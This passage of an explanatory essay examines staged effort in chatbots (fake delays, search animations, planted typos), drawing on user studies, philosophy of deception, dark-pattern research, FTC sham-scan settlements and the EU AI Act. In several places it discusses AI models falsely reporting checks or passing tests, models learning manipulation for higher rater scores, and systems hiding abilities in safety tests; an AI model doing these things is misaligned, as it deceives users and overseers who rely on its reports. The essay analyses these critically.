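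Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. Others used one of three designs intended to make them think. The first made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, the second made them decide before seeing it and then let them change their minds, and the third showed it only if they clicked a button. Buçinca and colleagues call these cognitive forcing functions, a term from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs serve the same purpose. The table shows how well participants picked the right ingredient to remove.

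| | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Wait, decide first or click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

With the forcing designs, people followed 48% of the AI's wrong suggestions instead of 64%. But on the questions where the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people who had no AI.

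Overall accuracy hardly changed, probably because people using the forcing designs rejected some good suggestions along with the bad ones. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions. The overall averages imply that people were right on the remaining questions about 72% of the time with immediate suggestions and 67% with the forcing designs. This calculation is rough because the published averages are statistically adjusted.

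The experiment is weaker evidence for waiting in particular, because the main comparison combines all three designs, and Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between them. The wait was also staged effort, since participants saw the message "AI is processing the image" for 30 seconds although there was no real AI. We can't tell whether the message contributed to the result, or whether an honest one would have worked better.

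Buçinca and colleagues also split participants by "need for cognition", which is how much a person enjoys demanding mental work, and concluded that the designs helped the higher-scoring half more. The share of wrong AI suggestions that participants followed fell from 77% to 57% in that half and from 50% to 37% in the other, where the drop was not statistically significant. The difference in benefit may be smaller than this suggests, since both groups became much better at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%).

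When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they trusted and liked least. A company that chose its delays by user ratings could therefore reject the ones that help.

### Is it the waiting or the thinking?

In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of waiting from the effect of thinking first. They asked 398 people to write a short essay about the four-day working week. One group had no AI, and another had a chatbot that would write text for them from the start. In two further groups, the chatbot only gave guidance at first. In one of these, it would write text once the participant had stated a position and a supporting argument. In the other, each participant waited as long as someone in that group had, and the chatbot would then write text whatever the participant had written so far. Sixteen people in this last group still had an empty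 page when their wait ended.

Everyone then judged eight AI-written passages, four of them flawed, without any AI help.

| Access to AI-written text | Flaws found and correctly classified | Time spent judging |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | 38.3% | 22.2 minutes |
| After a set time | 44.7% | 20.3 minutes |
| After stating an argument | 44.2% | 17.4 minutes |

People who first had to write an argument judged the passages significantly faster than either of the other groups, but did not find significantly more flaws. They had spent longer on their essays than the group with immediate access, so they saved no time overall. The results give some support to the idea that thinking first helps more than merely waiting, but only with speed.

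Even that comparison has problems. Su and colleagues recruited the set-time group later instead of assigning people to it at random, and 34 of its 94 members finished their essays before the chatbot would write for them, 14 because of a software fault. The group also saw a progress circle that replayed another person's progress, so the control for honest friction was also staged. Because the delay came in an earlier task, the experiment does not show whether a pause before an answer makes people check that answer.

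### Six ways to slow down a chatbot

*Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026), a smaller study, compared six obstacles. Each of the 24 participants wrote eight paragraphs of 50 to 80 words, one with each obstacle, one with an ordinary chatbot and one alone. They rated their sense of ownership from 1 to 5, and later tried to recall what they had written and to recognise their own sentences. The table compares each obstacle with the ordinary chatbot, for which ownership averaged 2.00.

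| What the chatbot required or did | Gain in ownership | Better recall? | Better recognition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required prompts of at least 20 words and gave replies about half as long | 1.92 | Yes | No |
| Required users to draft their own answer first | 1.04 | No | No |
| Showed its reply only while users held down four keys | 1.00 | Yes | No |
| Showed its reply for 15 seconds at a time | 1.21 | Yes | No |
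| Replied with one sentence at a time | 1.38 | Yes | Yes |
| Replied only with questions | 2.25 | Yes | Yes |

All six designs increased ownership, but they also increased workload and writing time. Memory gains were less consistent, and only the two designs that never supplied a finished paragraph improved both recall and recognition.

Writing alone increased ownership even more (a gain of 2.71), had the highest average recall, and was faster on average than using any of the six designs. For a short paragraph, someone who cared mainly about remembering and owning the text would have done better without the chatbot.

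Participants also found ways around the obstacles. One met the 20-word minimum by adding strings of repeated letters. Another called the 15-second limit "a waste of time" because the text disappeared before they had finished reading.

None of the six was a plain delay. Chen and Gero had considered hiding replies until a waiting period ended, but decided that a long wait was out of proportion to a quick exchange and might feel like a punishment. They did not test whether people noticed mistakes in the chatbot's replies, so their study is evidence about involvement in writing, not about detecting errors.

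### A truthful message instead of a delay

A short message can also keep people thinking. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) reports a 704-person experiment on learning fraction arithmetic. Most participants practised with an AI assistant that gave complete answers only when they asked for them. Between exercises, some saw a message about how much help they had requested so far and what this meant for their skills, with a prompt to reflect on their understanding.

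The message multiplied the odds that people would ask for a complete answer by 0.47, which would reduce a 50% request rate to about 32%. It multiplied the odds of success on a later test without AI by 1.51, which would raise a 50% score to about 60%. Awarding more points for using less help had no detectable effect on either outcome.

This benefit is similar to the one friction is meant to provide, and the message produced it without holding back an answer or misrepresenting the system's work. But Maier and colleagues measured learning, so their result does not show that a message would help people catch a chatbot's mistakes.

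The wording of such messages probably matters. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), people responded better to direct advice such as "double-check for accuracy" than to general warnings that AI can make mistakes. But these were reactions to phrases, and people may like advice without following it.

### Who benefits from a delay?

To find out whether a delay helps users, a researcher has to record how often they accept right answers and how often they reject wrong ones. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers and 80 are right.

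| | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 60 | 20 | 12 | 8 | 68 |
| Delay that prompts checking | 64 | 16 | 6 | 14 | 78 |
| Delay that impresses users | 72 | 8 | 15 | 5 | 77 |
| Delay that makes users suspicious | 48 | 32 | 9 | 11 | 59 |

With the delay that prompts checking, users accept half as many wrong answers and slightly more right ones. The delay that impresses users raises their acceptance of both right and wrong answers by 15 percentage points. It benefits the operator by making users admire the product more, but it doesn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

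This difference barely shows in the total number of good decisions, 78 against 77, because being easily impressed works well when the chatbot is usually right. If only 20 of the 100 answers were right and users accepted the same percentages of right and wrong answers as before, the impressive delay would reduce good decisions from 47 to 38, while the delay that prompts checking would increase them to 72.

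Counting only the wrong answers people accept is not enough to judge whether a delay helps. With a delay, the suspicious users accept fewer wrong answers, but they reject so many right ones that they end up worse off.

Real experiments can produce the same pattern. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) sorted people's decisions into these four outcomes, using an AI that was right 75% of the time. The way the AI's advice was presented affected how often people agreed with it, but not how well they told correct advice from flawed advice. When people overruled the AI, they were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one.

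By this test, Buçinca and colleagues' forcing designs did help people tell right suggestions from wrong ones. They reduced how often people followed bad suggestions by 16 points, and probably lowered accuracy by only about 5 points when the AI was right. But users would wait a long time for this benefit. If the 30-second wait worked as well as the three designs did on average, it would prevent people from following about 4 wrong suggestions in every 100 questions, and would add 50 minutes of waiting, or about 12 minutes for each wrong suggestion avoided.

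A delay therefore makes more sense where a mistake would be serious. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), an analysis of 250,000 conversations, found productive friction mostly in high-stakes, nonroutine tasks, though it counted anything that slowed users down as friction, not just deliberate delays. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing designs only in the few cases where they are likely to improve the decision, based partly on how uncertain the AI is.

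Delaying doubtful answers could backfire if the system doesn't explain the delay. Users who take slowness as a sign of careful thought would trust those answers most.

### Would it still work if users knew the reason?

A delay that gives people time to think should still work when the system honestly explains the reason for it. For example, a system could display "Choose your own answer first. The AI's suggestion will appear in 30 seconds." This might work better than a false processing message because people would know what to do with the time. If a delay works only by making the system look hardworking, explaining it should remove most of its effect.

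One practical objection to disclosing the delay is that people who know an answer is ready may resent the wait, skip it if they can, or switch to a faster chatbot. Chen and Gero's participants knew about the obstacles, and some tried to get around them. But many also wanted the option to turn particular obstacles on for some tasks and off for others, and an operator can offer that choice only if it admits that the delay is deliberate.

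The experiments described here do not settle the question, because none compared a true and a false explanation for the same delay. A suitable test would have four groups. The first would get answers immediately, the second would wait behind a false "processing" message, and the third would wait after being told that the delay is meant to give them time to think. The fourth would also be advised to think first, but could see the answer at any time. If the fourth group caught as many wrong answers as the third, forcing users to wait would be unnecessary.

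## When does staging become deception or manipulation?

Staging becomes deception when someone uses it to make people believe something false. It becomes manipulation when it influences people's decisions without giving them good reasons. Falsely claiming to have checked an answer can be both, while ordinary typing dots are usually neither. Most disputes are about cases in between, such as displaying a stored answer word by word.

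### How the two differ

Philosophers commonly define deception as intentionally causing someone to hold a belief that the deceiver knows or thinks is false, a definition James Mahon discusses in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*. The deceiver doesn't have to state anything false. For example, a program that holds back a finished answer can make users think the model is still working.

Manipulation is harder to define. In *Technology, Autonomy, and Manipulation* (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Persuasion and coercion are different because people can see what is influencing them. By this definition, a fake search animation is manipulative if customers become more willing to pay because they take effort as a sign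 of quality, without noticing the animation's influence.

Deception and manipulation can each occur without the other. Suppose a coding assistant spent 40 minutes on a draft, and its developer has set it to mention the time spent whenever a user is about to reject a draft. The statement is true, so it isn't deceptive, but it is manipulative because it relies on the user's gratitude, and 40 minutes of work does not make a bad draft good. Now suppose a program installs an update behind a progress bar that runs on a timer. The bar is deceptive because the user wrongly believes that it tracks the installation, but it isn't manipulative because the user has no decision to make that depends on that belief.

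In *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless* (2022), Michael Klenk argues that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. A guilt trip, for example, can work on someone who sees exactly what is happening. Klenk defines manipulation as careless influence, in which the manipulator wants a certain effect but doesn't choose the method for its ability to show the other person good reasons. A developer who tests several delays and keeps the one with the highest ratings fits this description well, because the developer chooses the delay for its effect on ratings, whether or not the wait tells users anything about the answer.

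These accounts differ on what disclosure can fix. If manipulation has to be hidden, a notice such as "We added this pause" ends it. On Klenk's account, the pause could still be manipulative if it kept working on people who had read the notice. The difference matters for chatbots because people sometimes respond to a tactic even when they know about it.

It is also hard to establish whether a model that reports a test it never ran intended anything. Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, proposes a definition that does not depend on intent. A statement by an AI system is deceptive if it leads people away from what they would believe under "semi-ideal" conditions, roughly those in which they have the relevant information and enough time to think. It is manipulative if it leads them away from the choices they would make under those conditions. "All the tests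 pass" would then be deceptive if readers would stop believing it once they saw the log. This definition also seems to cover honest mistakes, such as a wrong date in a history answer, so it is less useful for assigning blame than for deciding what to guard against.

### Can deception be benevolent?

Eytan Adar, Desney Tan and Jaime Teevan defend some staging in *Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction* (2013). They define benevolent deception as deception meant to benefit the user as well as the developer. One of their examples is the 1ESS, an American telephone switch of the 1960s. When the switch failed to connect a call properly, it could put the caller through to a wrong number. Callers assumed they had misdialled, tried again, and kept trusting the telephone system. They were spared an error message, but they blamed themselves for the company's fault, and a stranger had to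 answer the phone.

Adar and colleagues explain such designs with a model from criminology, in which a suspect needs a motive, the means and an opportunity. Designers often have a motive when a system does not behave as people expect or want. Tan and colleagues apply the model to chatbot delays. The motive might be to encourage reflection or reduce human error, the means is control over what users see, and the opportunity exists because users cannot easily check how long the processing took.

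The model helps predict where staging will occur, but means and opportunity don't distinguish a developer who slows a chatbot to make its answers look deeper from one who slows it so that users stop and think. Motive is hard to verify from outside, and companies often have more than one. Intuit, for example, wanted customers to feel calm, and calm customers may also accept the fee more easily.

According to Tan and colleagues, whether a benevolent deception is acceptable depends partly on whether a truthful alternative was available and on how the deception affects trust in the long run. The question about alternatives is particularly useful because outsiders can often answer it. If TurboTax had been checking entries as customers typed them, as Waddell suspected, it could have replaced the animation with the message "We checked each entry as you went along", which might have reassured people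 just as well.

### Deception about the machine itself

In *Robot Betrayal*, John Danaher (2020) classifies robot deception by what it misleads people about. External state deception misleads them about the world outside the robot. Superficial state deception suggests that the robot has a capacity or inner state that it lacks, and hidden state deception conceals one that it has. Falsely telling a programmer that all the tests pass is external, because it misleads them about the code. Showing a search animation when no search is running is superficial, and planting a typo is hidden because it conceals that the system can spell. Displaying "thinking" while withholding a finished answer is both superficial and hidden, since it suggests work that is not happening and conceals that the work is done.

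Danaher considers hidden state deception the most serious kind and compares it to betrayal. An example is a robot that seems to look away while a concealed camera keeps recording. Danaher argues that superficial state deception is best not thought of as deception, partly because we also judge other people's inner states by how they behave. This argument is reasonable for emotions but much weaker for effort, because someone can check a server log to see whether a program searched 36 websites, while it may be impossible to settle whether a robot that acts sad is sad. The ranking also fits staged mistakes poorly, because the seriousness of concealing an ability ranges from minor, as when a shopping chatbot hides that it can spell, to very serious, as when a system hides a dangerous ability in a safety test.

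The robot that looks away also illustrates what Brenda Leong and Evan Selinger (2019) call dishonest anthropomorphism in *Robot Eyes Wide Shut*. People respond to human-like features almost automatically, and a designer can exploit this by using a feature that does not mean what it would in a person. Averted eyes normally mean that someone has stopped watching, an "um" that a speaker is working out what to say, and a corrected typo that someone noticed a slip. Designers can therefore test a cue by asking what it means between people and whether that is true of the machine.

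Simone Natale's *Deceitful Media* (2021) uses the term "banal deception" for milder, everyday illusions that make technology easier or more pleasant to use, such as an assistant's human-sounding voice. Users take part in the illusion, often without much thought, and benefit from it. Typing dots fit this description well. Natale doesn't consider banal deception harmless, because illusions that people hardly notice can become part of their habits. A typing indicator that fools nobody may still, over time, help accustom people to treating software as someone who is thinking about them.

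### Dark patterns in chatbots

Researchers who study manipulative interfaces call them dark patterns. Two recent classifications apply the idea to chatbots, though neither is mainly about staged effort.

In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) drew on earlier research and 482 incident reports to describe 11 patterns in five categories. They define these patterns as manipulative or deceptive strategies, intended or not, that steer users towards beliefs or actions they might not otherwise adopt. Good advice also steers users in this way, so the definition depends mostly on the words "manipulative or deceptive". Elsewhere, they more helpfully describe steering people away from their own stated or reasonably inferred interests.

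Tan and colleagues attribute the term "performative deliberation", meaning hesitation or slow pacing that simulates thought, to Shi and colleagues. The term describes one kind of staged effort well, but it does not appear in Shi and colleagues' paper, and none of the paper's 11 patterns covers slow pacing. The closest are "opaque reasoning processes", which includes invented justifications, and "interaction padding", which means needlessly long replies or too many follow-up questions.

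Shi and colleagues also interviewed 34 people, mostly in their twenties. For each pattern, participants compared a reply that used it with a neutral reply to the same request. They recognised about 7.5 of the 11 patterns on average. Thirty-one noticed that an assistant was pushing a brand, but only 19 noticed padding and 17 noticed excessive flattery. They had been asked to look for manipulation, so we expect users to notice less in ordinary life.

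In the opaque reasoning scenario, the assistant supplied academic references that appeared to be made up. Thirteen participants held the model responsible, 11 the company and 2 the user. Shi and colleagues argue that responsibility should rest with the organisations that build these systems, whatever users think.

The other classification comes from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026) lists 37 patterns in five areas, two of which are close to staging. One covers chatbots that misrepresent what they are, overstate what they can do or falsely imply that they experience a conversation. The other covers playacting, emotional language and simulated vulnerability that encourage people to form a relationship with the system. The report recommends making roleplay and simulated emotion opt-in.

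For this study, the researchers started from patterns that others had found in websites, games and apps, and worked out which could occur in chatbots. They included some real examples, but they describe the effects on users as hypothetical and did not measure how common the patterns are. The headline of 404 Media's news report, *New Study Reveals the Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’ of AI Chatbots*, wrongly suggests that they had measured what chatbots do.

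Joshi and colleagues point out that a chatbot's dark patterns can come from the model's output without any designer having wanted them. But only some platforms have them, which suggests that design choices often play a part. The same reasoning applies when models report work they didn't do, such as checks they never ran. If one company's model does this far less often than another's, the second company can't easily argue that the problem is unavoidable.

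### The objection to slower chatbots

In April 2026, the technology journalist Mike Elgan objected to the advice that developers might deliberately pace their chatbots' answers. Elgan argued that slowing a system down to manipulate how people see it is unethical and encourages dangerous delusions about what AI is. The article's subheading ends with the statement that the proposal "makes me trust the researchers less".

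The experiment offers some support for the worry about false beliefs. One of Tan and colleagues' participants, who waited 20 seconds for each answer, assumed that the AI was providing a lot of information and so "was taking a little time to generate", when the software was actually holding the answer back. People interviewed for *Watching AI Think* (2026) also commonly took a chatbot's displayed thinking time as effort. Users of an emotionally supportive version felt that it was pausing to think about them. Users of a version that presented itself as an expert thought it was working on a better suggestion, and described trusting its advice more. These are self-reports, so they are better evidence of what users believe than of what they do.

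Elgan's criticism is fairer to the researchers' advice than to the researchers themselves. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that deliberate pacing "sits uneasily between positive friction and potential deception". They also warn that beginners may trust slow answers too much while experts remain sceptical. Their experiment did not test this, but the warning is consistent with the finding that people rely more on signs of effort when they can't judge quality for themselves. But a developer who paces answers to influence perceived quality, as the paper suggests, has a reason to ignore its advice about telling users.

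A version of Elgan's article published on 1 May is titled *AI chatbots need 'deception mode'* (2026). Such a mode would answer much of the objection if users had to turn it on themselves, because anyone who asks for human-like pauses knows they are artificial.

### Four defences of staging

Many users prefer staging, but this doesn't show that they would accept it if they knew about it. A majority of Buell and Norton's participants chose a slow travel site with a search display over an instant one, but they did not know that the search was simulated. When people do recognise a dark pattern, they usually reject it. Shi and colleagues' participants preferred the manipulative reply in only about 18% of such cases.

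About a third of the people who recognised excessive flattery still preferred it, and one participant described it as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way". Another liked a flattering guess at their IQ without entirely believing it. It would be odd to say these people were deceived. Their preference carries weight because they recognised the flattery, whereas most users of a fake search cannot tell that it is fake.

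Another defence is that everyone knows it is a show. This works for Turing's game, where the interrogator has agreed that the other side may use tricks, but not for the tax animation, since Waddell had to read the website's source code to find out how it behaved. Knowing about a tactic in general may not protect people from it either. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), an experiment on manipulative chatbots, people briefed in advance spotted more dark patterns but complied with them about as often as people who had not been briefed. Warnings during the conversation did change behaviour, though not when the researchers added a prompt to stop and think.

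The experiment tested patterns such as bias towards a brand, so staged effort might work differently, but there is reason to expect similar results. Joshi and colleagues argue that some dark patterns can influence even people who know they are talking to a chatbot, because these patterns rely on social habits such as returning favours. Buell and Norton also use the habit of returning favours to explain the labor illusion. A label next to the animation would therefore probably help more than a sentence in the terms of service.

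A few seconds of staged delay often do each person only a tiny amount of harm, but the harm adds up. If a service handled 100 million prompts a day (an invented figure) and added 7 seconds to each, its users would together spend an extra 22 years waiting every day. Users can also lose information, because a wait that comes before every answer no longer helps them decide which answers to check. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum would add that manipulation damages people's autonomy even when it does them no other harm, because it interferes with their ability to decide for their own reasons.

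People may also feel wronged when they find out. Some of Shi and colleagues' participants did not notice the pattern until the researchers explained it, and then said they felt lied to. One said, "I would have been subtly influenced". An operator who thinks that nobody is harmed should be willing to find out how users react when they are told.

One defence of staging is that human manners are staged too. A doctor who already knows a test result may pause before giving bad news, and a shop assistant may look in the stockroom for something that is almost certainly sold out. We generally think of this as tact, so the defence holds that software should be allowed to do the same.

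Human politeness is different partly because a person who pauses for us gives up some of their own time, which shows a little real consideration even when the pause achieves nothing else. An artificial delay takes time only from the user. People also learn the conventions of politeness from childhood and can practise them on each other, while only the operator knows how a chatbot's pauses work and can change them overnight for millions of users. Tarsney argues, for separate reasons, that AI should be held to stricter standards of honesty than people, but even our ordinary standards rule out the worst cases. Politeness excuses a chatbot that says "Thanks for waiting", but it doesn't excuse one that says "I've double-checked this" when it hasn't, just as it wouldn't excuse a mechanic who lies about having tested the brakes.

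### Four questions and five cases

Four questions help to distinguish harmless staging from deception or manipulation. Does the display cause a false belief? Is that belief relevant to whether people should rely on the answer? Who benefits from the display? Would users still accept the display if they knew it was staged? It isn't enough that the display would still work on them, because a guilt trip can work even on people who recognize it.

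| Display | False belief? | Bears on reliance? | Whom does it serve? | Would informed users accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing dots while a reply is on its way | Not if users know it is a chatbot | Hardly | Users and operator | Yes |
| Stored answer that appears gradually | Perhaps, that the model is writing it now | Sometimes | Users and operator | Probably |
| Search animation with no search | Yes, that a search is under way | Yes | Mainly the operator | Unlikely |
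| Planted typo | Yes, that it was a genuine slip | A little | Mainly the operator | Unlikely in most products |
| False claim of checking | Yes, that a check took place | Yes, directly | The operator, if anyone | No |

Only some of these judgments rest on experiments. The first two questions should count most, because a false belief that gives people a reason to rely on an answer can lead them to a bad decision even when the designer meant well. The other two matter more when the false belief is vague or trivial.

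Typing dots are the easiest case to justify, as long as they run only while the chatbot is preparing a reply. They make a long wait less annoying and give no indication of how good the answer will be. They become deceptive if the operator uses them to pass the chatbot off as a person, or runs them for ten seconds before showing a finished reply to make it seem carefully considered.

A stored answer that appears gradually is harder to judge. If the pacing just makes the text easier to read, users have little reason to object. If they take it as a sign that the model is writing a new answer, they credit it with work it did not do for them. The experiment that Chen and colleagues propose could help show how users interpret the pacing. The age of an answer also matters a great deal for questions about train times or the latest tax rates, though not for one about the capital of France. A label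 such as "Saved answer from 3 March" would show readers that the answer is stored and how old it is, and the operator could still choose a comfortable pace.

Search animations differ in what they fake. Suppose a travel site searches 36 airlines in half a second, then takes five seconds to show their names. Only the timing is false, so a customer who concludes that the site searched widely is right. The site could avoid the false timing by showing "Searched 36 airlines" next to instant results. If it searched only three airlines but showed all 36 names, the display would give customers a false reason to stop looking elsewhere. That would deceive them about something that matters to the purchase, and it would be manipulative on both Klenk's account and the hidden-influence account.

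A planted typo misleads people more about the writer than about the answer. In Bluvstein and colleagues' experiment, corrected typos still had an effect when people knew that the agent was a chatbot, but nobody told them that the typo was deliberate, and few customers would likely be glad to hear it. In an ordinary customer-service chat, the typo is a small deception with a commercial purpose. It becomes more serious if it persuades people to follow advice that they would otherwise question. The judgment would be different in a language lesson or a game, where users may want a partner who makes mistakes.

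A false claim of checking fails on every count, because it concerns what a user needs to know when deciding whether to check the answer, and an operator cannot disclose that it is false without withdrawing it. Whether it counts as deception in the traditional sense depends on who knew it was false. If an operator instructs a model to write "I have double-checked this" when no check takes place, the operator is deceiving users. If the model produces the sentence unprompted, there may be no deceiver at first. But once a company's own tests show that its model does this, the company knows that some of its customers will believe in checks that never happened, and it can no longer treat each case as an innocent error.

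## What do laws and company rules forbid, and what could be enforced?

Faked effort is most clearly illegal when a company makes sales by using it to mislead customers about a fact that matters to them. American companies have paid tens of millions of dollars to settle cases over fake computer scans. Newer AI laws mostly require a system to disclose that it is an AI, so they rarely apply to a chatbot that discloses this and then pretends to think.

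### Sham computer scans

For years, the American retail chain Office Depot offered customers free computer checks. Staff ran PC Health Check, a program from Support.com, while the customer watched. The program first displayed checkboxes for four common problems, such as slowness and frequent crashes, and then appeared to scan for malicious software. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, the scan did not affect the diagnosis. If any box was ticked, the program reported signs of malware and recommended repairs that could cost hundreds of dollars.

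The FTC's complaint, *Federal Trade Commission v. Office Depot* (2019), dates the practice from at least 2009 to November 2016. An employee told managers in 2012, "I cannot justify lying to a customer". Office Depot kept telling staff to turn at least half of the checks into sales, and paid extra commission to those who met their weekly goals. It suspended the program only after a Seattle television station reported that stores were finding malware on brand-new computers.

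In March 2019, the FTC announced that Office Depot would pay $25 million and Support.com $10 million over charges of deceptive practices. The agency later sent customers 541,247 refund checks averaging $63.35. It had also charged Support.com with giving Office Depot the means to deceive, and a company that sells software for faking an AI system's checks could face a similar charge. Such a charge would be much harder to bring over a general tool, such as a simulated text stream, that has many honest uses.

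In the second case, the FTC (2024) alleged that Restoro and Reimage, two companies based in Cyprus, used fake Windows warnings to frighten people into scanning their computers, and that the scans typically found serious problems whatever the computer's condition. The software to "fix" these problems cost $27 to $58. Telemarketers then often told buyers they also needed a technician, for $199 to $499 more, according to the FTC (2024). The companies agreed to pay $26 million.

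Both cases ended in settlements, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. In both, the FTC objected mainly to false diagnoses. The cases do not establish that a scan run only for show is illegal if the diagnosis is correct.

Recovering money has also become harder since the Office Depot case. In 2021, the US Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the section of the FTC Act used in that case does not allow the FTC to obtain refunds. The FTC can still obtain them when a company breaks a specific rule, such as the Telemarketing Sales Rule, which it also relied on in the Restoro case. A chatbot that fakes effort on a screen would not normally break that rule. The FTC could seek an order to stop the practice, but would probably have to go through a slower administrative process before it could ask a court for refunds.

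### Would a fake "analysing" message be illegal?

Under the FTC's policy statement on deception (1983), a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead people who are acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose or do about a product. The FTC does not have to show that anyone was fooled. It considers the overall impression, including an advertisement's format (FTC, 1983, 2016), so an animation can mislead without words.

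Suppose a paid chatbot finishes an answer in one second and then displays "Analysing your request…" for seven more. The system did analyse the request, so the message is false only about timing. The company might argue that reasonable users take the message to mean "please wait". That argument would be weak if internal documents showed the company wanted users to think the model was still working, because the FTC presumes that an interpretation is reasonable when the seller intended it. If a message has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one.

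It is harder to settle whether the message is material, meaning that it matters to people's decisions. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, but a company can offer evidence against this. It could cite Tan and colleagues, who found that longer waits made no significant difference to trust and little to behaviour. If the delay had increased subscriptions, the FTC could reply with the company's own data. The FTC also accepts as evidence a reliable survey, or a higher price than that of a comparable product without the advertised feature.

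A deception case is much stronger when the message describes what the customer is paying for. An insurance site that displays "Comparing 36 insurers" when it compared three has misstated its main service. A tax program does the same if it reports checking a deduction against bank records it never opened. The FTC presumes that claims about a product's purpose and performance are material, and it counts failing to perform a promised service as a possible deception. Saying in the terms of service that progress messages are "illustrative" would probably not help, since small print may not correct a misleading claim.

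The FTC generally ignores obvious exaggeration, such as a slogan that a chatbot "thinks harder than Einstein". It is also cautious about bringing cases over products that are cheap, frequently bought and easy to judge, because their sellers want customers to come back. Chatbots are often cheap and frequently used, but many users cannot judge the answers, so the fear of losing customers should restrain a dishonest chatbot company less than it would a dishonest seller of products that are easy to judge.

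### The European ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative and deceptive AI systems, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, first published that same week, explains the conditions, all of which have to hold:

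- Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. As a result, they decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
- The distorted behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

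One of the Commission's examples of a subliminal technique is "temporal manipulation", in which a system alters how users perceive time and makes them impatient or dependent. This resembles an added delay, but a 7-second pause doesn't obviously have these effects, and even the listed examples are illegal only if they meet the other conditions.

The ban can apply even if nobody intended the deception. The Commission gives the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques because they earn it higher scores from human raters. The same process might teach a model to claim it ran checks that it never ran. However, the Commission would not normally treat incidental false output as a deceptive technique if the provider has warned users, added safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive areas such as health. An occasional false claim about a check might qualify for this exception, but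 a company would find it harder to call the claim incidental if its own tests kept finding it.

The ban requires significant harm, so it doesn't cover most staging. A search animation that persuades someone to pay €10 more for a flight is unlikely to cause that much harm. A medical chatbot could, if it falsely reported that it had checked a patient's medicines for dangerous interactions and the patient then took a harmful combination. The Commission reads the ban narrowly because the fines are so high, and it excludes "lawful persuasion", as Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) explains. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, so the final interpretation is up to the courts.

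### The duty to reveal that a system is an AI

Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Among other things, it requires providers to design chatbots, voice assistants and AI agents so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

The Digital Omnibus left the duty to reveal an AI's identity unchanged, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me?*, although some companies had expected a postponement. This package of amendments, published on 24 July according to Cuatrecasas's *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), delayed most of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The only extension under Article 50 was for machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. It applied to systems already on the market and ended on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's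 *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) gives calibrated trust as one purpose of this duty, meaning that people should use the information to adjust their trust and avoid relying on the system too much. But the provider only has to reveal that the system is an AI. A chatbot can meet this duty by opening with "You are talking to an AI" and still show a search animation when it isn't searching.

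The disclosure duty makes staged mistakes less convenient. When the Commission considers whether a system is obviously an AI, it looks at factors such as writing and speech patterns, tone of voice and profile pictures. A company that adds "ums" or deliberate typos therefore weakens its case for leaving out the AI notice. The system must also identify itself if the conversation suggests that someone is confused about whether it is an AI, and a vague word like "assistant" isn't enough.

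AI agents have to identify themselves as AI to the people instructing them at key steps, such as when they report on a task. This disclosure reminds a programmer that an AI wrote "all the tests pass", but it doesn't show whether any tests ran.

Article 50's disclosure duty does not cover staging in simple rule-based replies, because these do not count as AI. It also does not apply when a human agent properly reviews and sends AI-written messages, so an agent who waits a few seconds to seem more human has nothing to disclose under the article.

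### European consumer law

The 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive is probably the EU's best tool against faked effort. It bans misleading actions and omissions about the main characteristics of a product or service. The Commission confirms in its 2026 guidelines that this ban applies alongside Article 50 of the AI Act, so a company can still break it even if it tells users they are dealing with an AI.

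It is also much easier to apply than Article 5, because an authority does not have to prove significant harm. It only has to show that a practice is likely to make an average consumer take a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise take. In its 2021 guidance, the Commission included continuing to use a service by scrolling among such decisions. A free chatbot could therefore break the rules if a misleading display keeps people using it.

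In a 2024 case, *Compass Banca*, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can impair the decisions of even an average consumer, whom EU law assumes to be reasonably well informed and observant. That could help an authority argue that a display such as a fake progress bar exploits the effort heuristic. The court has also accepted that accurate information can mislead if a company presents it in a way that distorts people's decisions. This might cover a true but irrelevant reminder that the assistant spent 40 minutes on a draft.

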